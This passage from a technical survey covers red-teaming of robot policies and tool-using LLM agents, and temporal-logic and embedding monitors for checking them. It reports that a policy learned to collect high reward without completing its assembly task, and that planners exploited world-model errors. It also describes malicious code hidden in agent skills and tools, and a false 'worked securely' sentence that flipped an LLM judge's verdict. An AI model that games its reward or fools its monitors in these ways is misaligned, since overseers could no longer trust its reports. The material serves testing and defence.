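Those tests used the benchmarks' instructions unchanged. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for instructions that describe a task correctly but make the robot fail. They gave GPT-4o (May 2024) a picture of the scene and a brief task name, such as "open drawer", and had it write five sets of instructions. They kept the set whose instructions differed most from one another by embedding distance, and the robot attempted each instruction in a simulator. They then added the instructions that led to failure to GPT-4o's next prompt as examples and repeated the process.

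The main target was 3D Diffuser Actor (February 2024), a policy trained on demonstrations. On the CALVIN benchmark, it succeeded about 90% of the time with the original instructions, 67% with GPT-4o's rephrasings, and 53% with instructions from the search. On RLBench, whose training instructions follow fixed templates, success fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA, a much larger model, picked up a Coke can in 76% of attempts with the original instruction and 31% with the new ones. Instructions that made 3D Diffuser Actor fail also often made GR-1 (December 2023) fail, although GR-1 was not used in the search.

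The feedback loop explains only part of this. More rounds did lower success further on CALVIN, but the RLBench and OpenVLA results come from GPT-4o's first attempt, before it had seen any failures. These policies were so sensitive to wording that a search was hardly necessary. A few instructions are also questionable. One of the hardest instructions for the task of pushing an object into a drawer was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", which doesn't mention pushing anything. A robot that opens the drawer and stops has done what it was told, so this is another example of the problem of admissible prompts.

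Karnik and colleagues also looked at safety, which they defined as not knocking objects off the table. In one run, objects fell even though the instruction was to rotate an object slightly while keeping it in place. They show only a few such runs and give no rates. Their search used success and failure as feedback, not safety.

### Keeping one instruction of each kind

A search that always builds on the worst failures tends to return many versions of the same instruction. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this by keeping an archive with a separate cell for each kind of solution. A new candidate competes only with the occupant of its cell. The search then builds further candidates from the occupants, including candidates for other cells.

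Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, applied this to robot instructions. Their method, Q-DIG, keeps an archive of instructions with eight cells, one for each style, such as step-by-step instructions, rare vocabulary, slang and needless adverbs. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) rewrites an instruction from the archive in a chosen style, and the robot attempts the new instruction several times. GPT-4o also judges which style the new instruction belongs to.

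The search does not simply look for the highest failure rate. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the quality of an instruction is

J = p(1 − p),

which is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. An instruction that always fails scores 0, the same as one that always works. This discourages gibberish and instructions for a different task, because the robot would fail at those every time. It also turns a yes-or-no outcome into a graded score. With ten attempts, two successes give J = 0.16 and four give 0.24, so the search can prefer one instruction to another. The price is several robot runs for every instruction, and Srikanth and colleagues could afford only 3 to 12 rounds of search.

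The Q-DIG paper compares its method with its own runs of Embodied Red Teaming and with plain rephrasing on LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that all start from the same scene. The table shows success rates in per cent for OpenVLA-OFT (a faster version of OpenVLA, February 2025) and two of the policies from SafeManip.

| Source of instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
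| Plain rephrasing | 90.3 | 90.7 | 28.2 |
| Embodied Red Teaming | 66.2 | 62.3 | 18.1 |
| Q-DIG | 63.9 | 67.5 | 33.7 |

The two stronger policies handled plain rephrasing much better than 3D Diffuser Actor had on CALVIN, but both searches still lowered their success rates by about 30 percentage points. Q-DIG did not cause more failures overall than the older method, Embodied Red Teaming, which is unsurprising given its objective. Its instructions were more varied, covering 97% of the eight styles compared with 33% for Embodied Red Teaming, although only Q-DIG was given those styles as targets. Participants in a 40-person study also ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most human-like.

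Some failures also occurred on a physical robot. A policy that pushed a Coke can in nine of ten attempts with the original instruction failed all ten with one of Q-DIG's instructions. After further training with other Q-DIG instructions added to the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the instruction it had failed on.

### Changing the scene and keeping the instruction

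The same research group then searched over environments. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers, which set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of surfaces. Because these inputs are numeric, Q-DEG can use the kind of search that works for the car transmission. It draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers and shifts the distribution toward scenes that score well. If a change would make the instruction no longer match the scene, for instance by moving the bowl away from the plate in "pick up the bowl next to the plate", a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to restore the match.

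The archive has 10,000 cells, arranged by the policy's internal activations at the start of a run, so scenes that look alike to the network compete with each other. The robot attempts each scene four times. Scenes in which it always fails count as zero, so the only possible failure rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Many scenes therefore tie, and a search that rewarded only improvements over a cell's best scene would often get no signal. Q-DEG instead compares each new failure rate f with a threshold t that rises slowly:

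t ← 0.9 t + 0.1 max(f, t).

If a cell's threshold is 0 and a scene has a failure rate of 0.75, the scene scores 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene with the same failure rate still scores 0.675, even though it does not improve on the first. The reward declines gradually as the search finds additional difficult scenes in the same cell.

π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of attempts on the original scenes of LIBERO-Spatial, but in 38.0% on scenes from Q-DEG. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 96.2% to 47.2%. Q-DEG also found more varied scenes than a search for failure alone. Random sampling over the full range of all 25 numbers did badly because the policies failed so consistently that few scenes met the requirement of at least one success, which is the opposite of why it did badly in the transmission tests. For π0-FAST (January 2025), a version of π0, no scene met this requirement in 3,200 attempts.

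### Policies that act on what they see

Q-DEG's experiments used LIBERO-Spatial, which Srikanth and colleagues had found unsuitable for testing instructions. Each of its tasks has its own starting scene, so a policy can recognise the task from the picture without reading the instruction. To measure this effect, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *When Vision Overrides Language*) ran three policies on LIBERO with the instruction removed, then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that each assign a new, feasible instruction to a familiar scene. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the task groups.

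| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, original instruction | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO, no instruction | 69.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 |
| LIBERO-CF, did the new task | 0.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| LIBERO-CF, did the old task instead | 78.6 | 45.0 | 60.9 |

With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than two thirds of the tasks. When the instruction named a new task, all three policies carried out the one they had learned for that scene far more often than the new one. On the new tasks, OpenVLA-OFT touched the right object only 5% of the time and the other two policies about 30%, though some failures may reflect a lack of skill with unfamiliar objects. In one group of tasks, removing the old target object from the scene raised average success from 20% to 40%. In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, success without an instruction was at most 10.2% because all the tasks share one scene.

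Policies follow instructions better when the training scenes require them to use the instruction. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scenes with several objects that the robot could plausibly pick up, only one of which matched the instruction. In 100 test scenes, π0.5 reached the named object 74% of the time. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, it reached that one 72% of the time, so the instruction affected which object it chose. But when the instruction was empty, the robot still reached for an object in every scene and lifted one in 64%. It behaved almost identically when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

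Kondoh and colleagues trained a robot policy to link instructions more closely to actions. They paired recorded actions with instructions from other tasks, trained a network to recognise the mismatch, and used its output as part of the reward for offline reinforcement learning. They tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO, which applies fixed changes to LIBERO's tasks. When only the wording changed, π0.5 succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task group, and their policy in 94% to 99%. When the task itself changed, π0.5 succeeded in 10% to 55% and their policy in 26% to 63%. These results suggest that training on mismatched pairs helps, although most attempts at changed tasks still failed. They did not search for instructions that would make the policy fail, so its performance on such instructions is unknown.

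A policy may also score high on reworded instructions because it ignores the instruction. This creates another kind of plateau for a falsifier. Even if the monitor has fine-grained numerical margins and the instructions vary widely, the robot makes much the same movement each time, so the monitor's score barely changes. If the search finds no violation, a tester could mistake this for evidence that the policy is safe under any wording. If it does find one, the cause may be the scene, and the original instruction might have led to the same violation.

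Before starting a search, a tester can check whether the instruction affects the policy's actions. Fang and colleagues compute the policy's action with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference to make the robot follow its instructions more closely. The size of that difference also indicates how much the instruction matters in a given scene. If it is close to zero throughout a run, searching over scenes is likely to be more productive than searching over words.

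### Joining the monitors to an instruction search

No published study appears to have used temporal monitors to guide a search over robot instructions. *SABER* (2026) comes close. It trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to make small edits to LIBERO instructions, and one of its three objectives is to make the robot violate constraints. *Logic-VLA* (2026) and *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) instead use temporal-logic formulas to specify the task the policy should perform.

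Huang and colleagues tested two handwritten additions to the instruction on a version of GR00T N1.5. The short one was an instruction to put safety before success, and the long one listed the rules in all eight categories. The share of runs with a violation fell only slightly, from 71.8% to 69.4% with the short text and 65.1% with the long one. Success fell from 43.9% to 26.4% with the short text and 6.9% with the long one. The baseline figures conflict with results the paper reports elsewhere for what appears to be the same policy (54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of runs), so these numbers are rough. They suggest that unfamiliar text disrupted the task much more than it improved safety.

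Much of what a proper search needs already exists. Q-DIG and SafeManip both run on LIBERO-Goal with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, and SafeManip's monitors work on recorded runs. A combined system would store the simulator's state during each of Q-DIG's test runs, pass it to the monitors and use their output as the search objective. This would require four changes.

The monitors would need to return margins. SafeManip reduces every measurement to true or false, although many of its predicates contain thresholds. A grasp counts as stable if the object slips by less than 0.03 metres and turns by less than 0.3 radians relative to the gripper from one frame to the next. Dividing each margin by its limit avoids the scale problem, and the score for a hold is then the minimum over all its frames of

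min(1 − slip/0.03, 1 − turn/0.3).

If the worst frame of a hold has a slip of 0.012 metres and a turn of 0.24 radians, the score is min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2. A steadier hold might score 0.8, although both holds satisfy the LTLf rule. For collisions, the monitor allows forbidden contact for up to 20 frames, so the score could be 20 minus the length of the longest such contact in frames. If there is no contact, the score could instead be the distance to the nearest forbidden object.

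The search would also have to make the robot act. A robot that never grasps anything satisfies the grasp rule, just as an idle payments agent satisfies the rule about transfers. Instructions that cause the policy to do nothing would look safe, so the score should also reflect how close the gripper came to grasping an object.

Rewritten instructions must keep the task the same, or the monitors must change with them. SafeManip derives the list of objects the robot may touch from the task's definition of success. If a rewritten instruction asks for a different bowl, an obedient robot touches an object that isn't on the list, and the monitor reports a violation. The violation comes from a mismatch between the instruction and the monitor, not from a fault in the policy.

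Finally, the tester would have to compare instructions from the same starting positions, since Q-DEG's results show how much the scene alone can matter. With ten runs for each instruction and Q-DIG's settings for LIBERO, the search would take

10 tasks × 6 rounds × 10 instructions × 10 runs = 6,000 runs

per policy, three times as many as SafeManip used for each policy on LIBERO. That is feasible in a simulator. On a physical robot, the monitor would also have to do without the simulator's exact positions and contacts, a gap that Embedding Temporal Logic addresses by computing predicates from distances between embeddings.

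## Distances between embeddings as a graded score

A physical robot may have only camera images, and an agent's trace may contain free text, so there is often no quantity like speed to compare with a threshold. Encoders can embed both images and text, and the distance between an observation's embedding and a chosen example's embedding can serve as a margin.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) build a temporal logic (ETL) on distances between embeddings. To define a predicate, an engineer supplies one or more target images, such as images of an empty gripper. Let δ be the distance from the current frame's embedding to the nearest target embedding. The predicate holds if δ is at most a threshold ε, and its margin is ε − δ. If the robot must avoid something, such as fire,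 the margin is δ − ε instead. The recursive score then works as in STL.

In the paper's example, the rule is G(object not grasped), the threshold is 0.409, and the trace has four frames:

| Frame | Distance to nearest target | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

This trace violates the rule because its lowest margin is negative. The violation occurs only at the last frame, where the robot has grasped the object. The paper gives that margin as −0.019, probably computed from unrounded distances. Over the first three frames, the margin falls steadily towards zero, while a true-or-false predicate would keep the same value.

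The example uses straight-line (L2) distance. With this distance, the score still guarantees that the verdict will stay the same under small enough changes, but only changes to the embeddings, and 0.006 cannot be converted to centimetres. In an earlier paper on the same logic, *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025) ask what a distance of 0.1 between two images would mean, and list the choice of thresholds as an open problem.

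### Calibrating the threshold

The 2026 paper sets thresholds from recorded runs where the predicate's true value is known at every frame. One method is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of detections that are correct) and *recall* (the share of true events that the monitor detects).

The other method, *conformal calibration*, is meant for cases where a missed event is worse than a false alarm:

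1. In each calibration run, find the frames where the predicate is really true and record the largest distance among them. A threshold below this value would miss at least one of those frames.
2. Sort the recorded values from all n runs.
3. Choose an error level α and use the k-th smallest value as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 36.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 37th smallest value. The probability that the monitor detects every true frame of a new run is then at least 37/41, or about 90%.

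This guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new run's largest distance is then equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the ranking. Falsification breaks this assumption because a falsifier uses earlier scores to choose the next input and looks for unusual runs. With the ordinary procedure, the 90% therefore applies only to everyday runs, not to those that a search returns. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same problem in molecular design, where an algorithm uses a fitted model to decide what to test next. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved that the method can in theory be extended to any such process. The general version is impractical to compute,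 but they derived workable versions for some forms of black-box optimisation and active learning.

The guarantee also limits only missed events. This helps if the predicate describes a hazard, because missing the hazard would hide a violation. But if the rule requires the predicate to hold, a looser threshold hides violations. In the grasping example, raising the threshold from 0.409 to 0.43 would make the monitor accept all four frames.

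### Agreement with the true state

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on 100 runs of a simulated car that drives to goals in a square area. For reaching one goal, the monitor had an F1 of 0.85 and agreed with the true state in 98.6% of frames. But the reported precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never detected the goal would still have agreed about 95% of the time. Conformal calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For a rule about visiting two goals in order, the monitor was right in every test run.

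For three simulated robot-arm tasks, the table compares the F1 scores of ETL with those of two methods that measure how far a frame departs from frames from successful runs.

| Task | ETL, best-F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | Better of the two other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 |

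The real-robot test used DROID, a large collection of recorded demonstrations. On five episodes with two to four phases each, ETL had a mean F1 of 0.813, agreed with the true phase labels in 94.0% of cases, and got the order of the phases right in four episodes. In the fifth, the encoder produced embeddings that were too similar across phases. Qwen2-VL-2B (2024), a vision-language model that judged the same frames, had a mean F1 of 0.390 and got the order right in two episodes. It is a small and old model, so this comparison is weak evidence of how ETL would do against current ones.

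Results were worse in a further test on 15 DROID episodes. The predicate for releasing an object had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 0.163, which means that the monitor reported a release at nearly every frame. An open gripper looks much the same when it is approaching an object as when it has just released one. The paper reports the correct order, a grasp followed by a release, in all 15 episodes. But the researchers had selected the episodes because they contain that sequence, and a predicate that is almost always true will be true after any grasp.

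All of these tests check the sign of the margin, but none checks whether its size, which a search relies on, ranks runs correctly.

### Negation and small facts in text

The same construction works for text in principle. A rule for the payments agent could require the embedding of its message to the customer to be close to that of "I have verified the account," but the embedding of "I have not verified the account" is also close to it.

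Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check of this kind in a deployed agent system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction) falls below 0.60. With the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 (February 2024), it caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was 0.9608. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the threshold is 0.4, and this edit satisfies "the instruction is unchanged" with a margin of about +0.36, far from a violation.

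Embedding distance can mislead for the same reason as edit distance, because a reversal often changes fewer words than a restatement does. In Frias's examples, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity score mostly followed the overlap. When reversals were compared with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Good encoders therefore do capture negation, but wording has a larger effect in ordinary text. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten pairs.

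Changed facts cause the same problem. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) paired each of 8,327 test passages with a near-copy that had one altered fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and with a faithful rewrite in different words. A small embedding model, F2LLM-v2-80M, placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the test harder, but even when the rewrites were least expanded, the altered copies were closer on average. Training the model for this task raised the share of correct rankings from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

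Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing gives 50%. It suggests that training rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs and neglects such details. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. A rule about payment size should therefore be checked against the exact amount in the tool call.

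Negation can also affect image monitors, because the 2025 version of ETL allows targets described in words, such as "no object in the gripper". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed images and text together, "not" shifts the text embedding in a consistent direction, but the similarity between text and image reflects this shift poorly.

### Confidence as a signal over time

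A language model can also provide a numeric signal through its confidence in each step of its reasoning. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, applied STL to this signal. They had Qwen-7B (2023) solve 432 multiple-choice maths questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, along with two rewritten versions of each. With c as the confidence at a step and Δc as its change from the previous step, their three formulas were:

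- F(c > τ): the model eventually becomes confident.
- G(Δc ≥ −ε): confidence never drops sharply.
- G(|Δc| ≤ δ): confidence never changes sharply.

If the confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the changes are −0.3 and +0.2, so the second formula scores min(−0.1, 0.4) = −0.1. The researchers set negative scores to zero and used the result as an estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct.

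They judged these estimates mainly by *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When the model rated its own steps, the average rating had an error of 0.542, and the best STL variant reduced this to 0.076. When confidence came from token probabilities, STL did not help. Its best variant had an error of 0.114, compared with 0.107 for a smoothed average.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), is a better guide to this separation. Always answering "50%" gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the STL variants got between 0.218 and 0.257.

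Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, replaced the handwritten formulas with ones that an algorithm assembles from 14 templates, and trained a small network to adjust the thresholds to each question. They tested Qwen3-8B (April 2025), Gemma-3-12B (March 2025) and Llama-3-8B (April 2024) on exam maths, causal reasoning, science questions and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. On causal reasoning with Qwen3, their STL method had a calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.200 for the best existing method. Older methods did better elsewhere. On science questions with Llama, asking the model to rate its own answer gave a Brier score of 0.066, compared with 0.211 for the STL method. Formulas describing wrong reasoning overlapped more between tasks than those describing correct reasoning.

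In a test of how many formulas to use, the STL score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For falsification, ranking matters more than calibration, because a search only has to determine which of two runs is closer to a violation. The score also concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether a rule holds, and the payments agent may be entirely confident when it calls transfer too early. A search that minimised this score would find prompts that make the model unsure, much as the entropy measure did for the language-model driver. At best, confidence could break ties between runs on a plateau, and only if the tester has access to token probabilities or trusts the model's own ratings.

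### Searching with an imperfect score

The monitoring studies score finished traces and don't search for inputs. The 2025 paper on ETL comes closest to such a search, because it uses the score to plan a robot's actions. Its planner samples action sequences at random, uses a *world model* (a network that predicts what the robot will observe) to predict the resulting embeddings, and picks the sequence with the highest score. For the task of visiting two rooms in order, the plans scored 0.0001 with L2 distance and below zero with two other distances.

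A more thorough search can make such plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that minimise the distance between the predicted final embedding and that of a goal image. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance and samples new ones around them. With the world model DINO-WM, on a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. The planner had increasingly selected sequences whose outcome the model predicted too favourably. The predicted distance distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance, and the researchers found the failures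 only by executing the plans in the simulator.

Most of this error came from the world model. On frames the simulator produced, the distance to the goal did rise as the plans got worse. A falsifier that runs the real system and encodes real frames avoids prediction errors, but it can still exploit errors in how the frames are judged. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a robot's actual observations during training, and the robot's policy learned to collect high rewards on an assembly task it never completed.

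How a falsifier would exploit an encoder depends on the rule. For G(object not grasped), it looks for frames far from the target images. A shadow or a shifted camera might increase that distance as much as a grasp does. In the example, the violating frame was only 0.018 from the threshold. A search that varies lighting and camera position, as Q-DEG does, would be especially likely to find such false violations. For a rule about staying away from fire, the search needs frames that resemble the target, and an arbitrary change to the image is less likely to produce them.

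The tester therefore needs to confirm every candidate with a check that doesn't use the same encoder. In a simulator, the check can read the true state. On a physical robot, it can use another sensor, as the DROID test did when it took the true labels for "hold" and "release" from the gripper's position readings. A person can also review the video, or a language model can label the frames, though it makes mistakes too. If the check rejects a candidate, the tester can add its frames to the target images or the calibration data and continue the search.

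Confirming counterexamples with an independent check removes the false ones but does not find real violations that the encoder scores as safe, because the search moves away from them. To estimate how common these missed violations are, the tester would also have to run the check on a random sample of runs with positive scores.

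## Scoring the tool calls of an agent against temporal rules

The software around a tool-using agent can log every call exactly, so a monitor can check without an encoder whether the agent verified an account. An exact log also lets testers write more precise rules than the payments rule. The log doesn't solve the problem of the two-valued score, which the second half of this section covers.

### From a log to a rule

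Suppose the payments agent leaves this log:

1. lookup(payee: Acme), result: account 4471
2. verify(payee: Acme), result: no match
3. transfer(payee: Acme, amount: 900), result: done

A monitor that reads only the tool names accepts this run because a verification came before the transfer, but one that also reads the results can reject it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which checks recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, concludes that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

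The AgentLTL language of Elkoussy and Perez has predicates for most of what such a log contains:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Required call | Called(verify) |
| Number of calls | CalledN(transfer, 1, =) |
| Order | Before(verify, transfer) |
| Arguments | CalledWith(transfer, {payee: Acme}) |
| Result | CalledWithResult(verify, match, {payee: Acme}) |
| Deadline | WithinSteps(verify, transfer, 2) |

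The predicate Before(a, b) compares the first call to each tool and is false if either call is missing, so an agent that never pays anyone violates Before(verify, transfer). The payments rule therefore has to be Called(transfer) → Before(verify, transfer). The built-in predicates also examine the whole trace, regardless of the step at which the formula is being evaluated. If "search" and "cite" stand for Called(search) and Called(cite), a run that cites first and searches afterwards satisfies G(search → F cite). To check the order, a tester has to use an order predicate or write a custom predicate, which can take the current step into account.

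AgentLTL is a first-order language, which means that its formulas can contain variables. A variable ranges over values that the monitor collects from the trace, and the monitor substitutes each value and checks the resulting formulas one by one. For example:

for every payee p that received a transfer: CalledWith(verify, {payee: p})

If the agent pays Acme and Birch but verifies only Acme, the formula for Acme is true and the one for Birch is false, so the run violates the rule. One verification therefore no longer permits transfers to everyone. The rule still does not check that the verification came before the transfer, because the built-in order predicates accept only tool names, so a full version again needs a custom predicate. If the agent pays nobody, there are no values to substitute, and the rule counts as satisfied.

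### Grounding an answer in tool output

The same construction can test whether an agent's answer comes from its tools. The rule requires every identifier, file path or number in the final answer to appear in some tool output. Elkoussy and Perez applied it to 1,917 runs in which Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B (all 2026) had to find functions and classes in 16 Python repositories. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly in about half of the runs, but almost none of those correct answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez think the models answered from memory. Some answers may also have failed for a trivial reason, such as giving a full path that the tools had returned only in pieces.

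A stricter prompt, which told the models to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse, raised the share of answers counted as grounded. Most of the increase for the larger models came from refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) judge whether the trace supported each answer. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and the two agreed on 77.6%. The researchers interpreted this as showing that an answer must satisfy the rule for the judge to accept it, but that satisfying the rule is not enough. Their figures contradict this, because they imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both tests, so the judge accepted more answers that failed the rule than that satisfied it.

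### Measuring, enforcing and training compliance

To score a whole procedure, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules).

The weights depend on the type of rule. Rules that check the order of the whole sequence have a weight of 4, the order of a pair of calls 3, the number of calls 3, the choice of branch 2, arguments copied from the prompt 1.5, and exact arguments 1. Exact arguments have the lowest weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make all the later arguments wrong. The calculation doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same score.

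Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve procedures that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B dates from September 2025 and the other six models from 2026. The tools had names like tool_a and did integer arithmetic, so a model could not guess the procedure from the names. Each model did 360 runs without enforcement and 360 under each of two kinds of enforcement. "Warn" blocks a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. "Stop" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

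| Model | Compliance | With "warn" | With "stop" | Whole sequence in order | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 11.9% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
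| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 45.0% | 82.8% |

The last two columns refer to runs without enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but rarely made its calls in the required order. The researchers attribute such failures partly to models sending calls in parallel when the procedure requires them one after another. About 85% of the model's runs broke the most heavily weighted rule, so its compliance score of 0.735 does not mean that 73.5% of runs obeyed the rules.

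The researchers then used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct (2025) by reinforcement learning. Compliance made up half of the reward and the correct answer a quarter. The last quarter was exp(−d), where d is a weighted edit distance between the agent's trace and one reference trace. Adding, dropping or replacing a call adds 1 to d, and using the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. If the reference trace is lookup, verify, transfer, a payments agent that skips only the verification has d = 1 and gets exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for this part. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Since the reward had three parts, the temporal rules may account for only some of these gains.

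### Adding the state of the environment

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, present RAS-Eval, which they rewrote in 2026 and tested on newer models. It records a call and its return as two events, and its LTL includes operators that look backwards. With O for "at this step or some earlier one", the payments rule can become

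G(call to transfer → O(return from verify with success = true)).

This version rejects the log at the start of the section. It also rejects an agent that sends verify and transfer together without waiting for the answer. But the language has no variables and compares fields only with fixed values, so to require that the two calls concern the same payee, the tester must write a separate rule for each payee.

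RAS-Eval can also check files and other parts of the environment after each step. In one example, the agent runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory. A later step deletes the directory, so neither the log of calls nor the final state of the computer shows the violation. A program evaluates every predicate at every step and passes the truth values to nuXmv, an established model checker, which evaluates the formula. The encoding adds an empty state before the first event and another that repeats forever after the last, so a formula such as G(call to read) is false for every run.

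These observations made a large difference for attacks that hide malicious code in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that the agent installs. In runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the monitor found that 94.5% of these attacks succeeded when it had the observations, 20.0% when it had only the final state of the environment, and 7.0% when it had only the calls and returns.

Fu and colleagues also compared their monitor with language models as judges. They made four kinds of superficial change to the records of runs by Gemma-4-31B, such as adding a sentence that claimed the agent had worked securely. At least one of the changes reversed the security verdict of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge on 25.4% of runs, and on 40.9% when the judge could use tools to inspect the final environment. The formulas' verdicts never changed, and could not have, because the recorded events stayed the same. The formulas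 can still be wrong, though. An automated annotation agent wrote the 956 formulas for task completion, and the researchers revised 128 of them after spot checks, mostly because they were too strict. When the same method generated formulas for AgentDojo, another benchmark, the verdicts matched AgentDojo's own in 95.2% of cases for security and 84.5% for task completion.

In RAS-Eval, a security formula describes the attacker's goal, so a run that satisfies it is a failure. For each task, an attack agent writes an attack, runs it and checks the formulas. If the attack fails, the agent rewrites the text or code up to six times per goal and tries up to three goals. This procedure is effectively falsification. In the OpenCode software, the finished attacks succeeded in 93.8% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 43.9% with GLM-5.2 (2026). Code hidden inside a tool succeeded every time with both models.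 Neither model normally sees that code, so these violations are evidence about the whole system but only weak evidence about the model's decisions. Attacks through skills never succeeded against Mistral-Small-3.2 (June 2025), but it also completed none of those tasks, like the idle payments agent.

### Blocking a violation and finding one

A monitor can also prevent violations by checking each call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is writing it and makes the model generate a different one if the call would break a rule. On customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 (August 2025).

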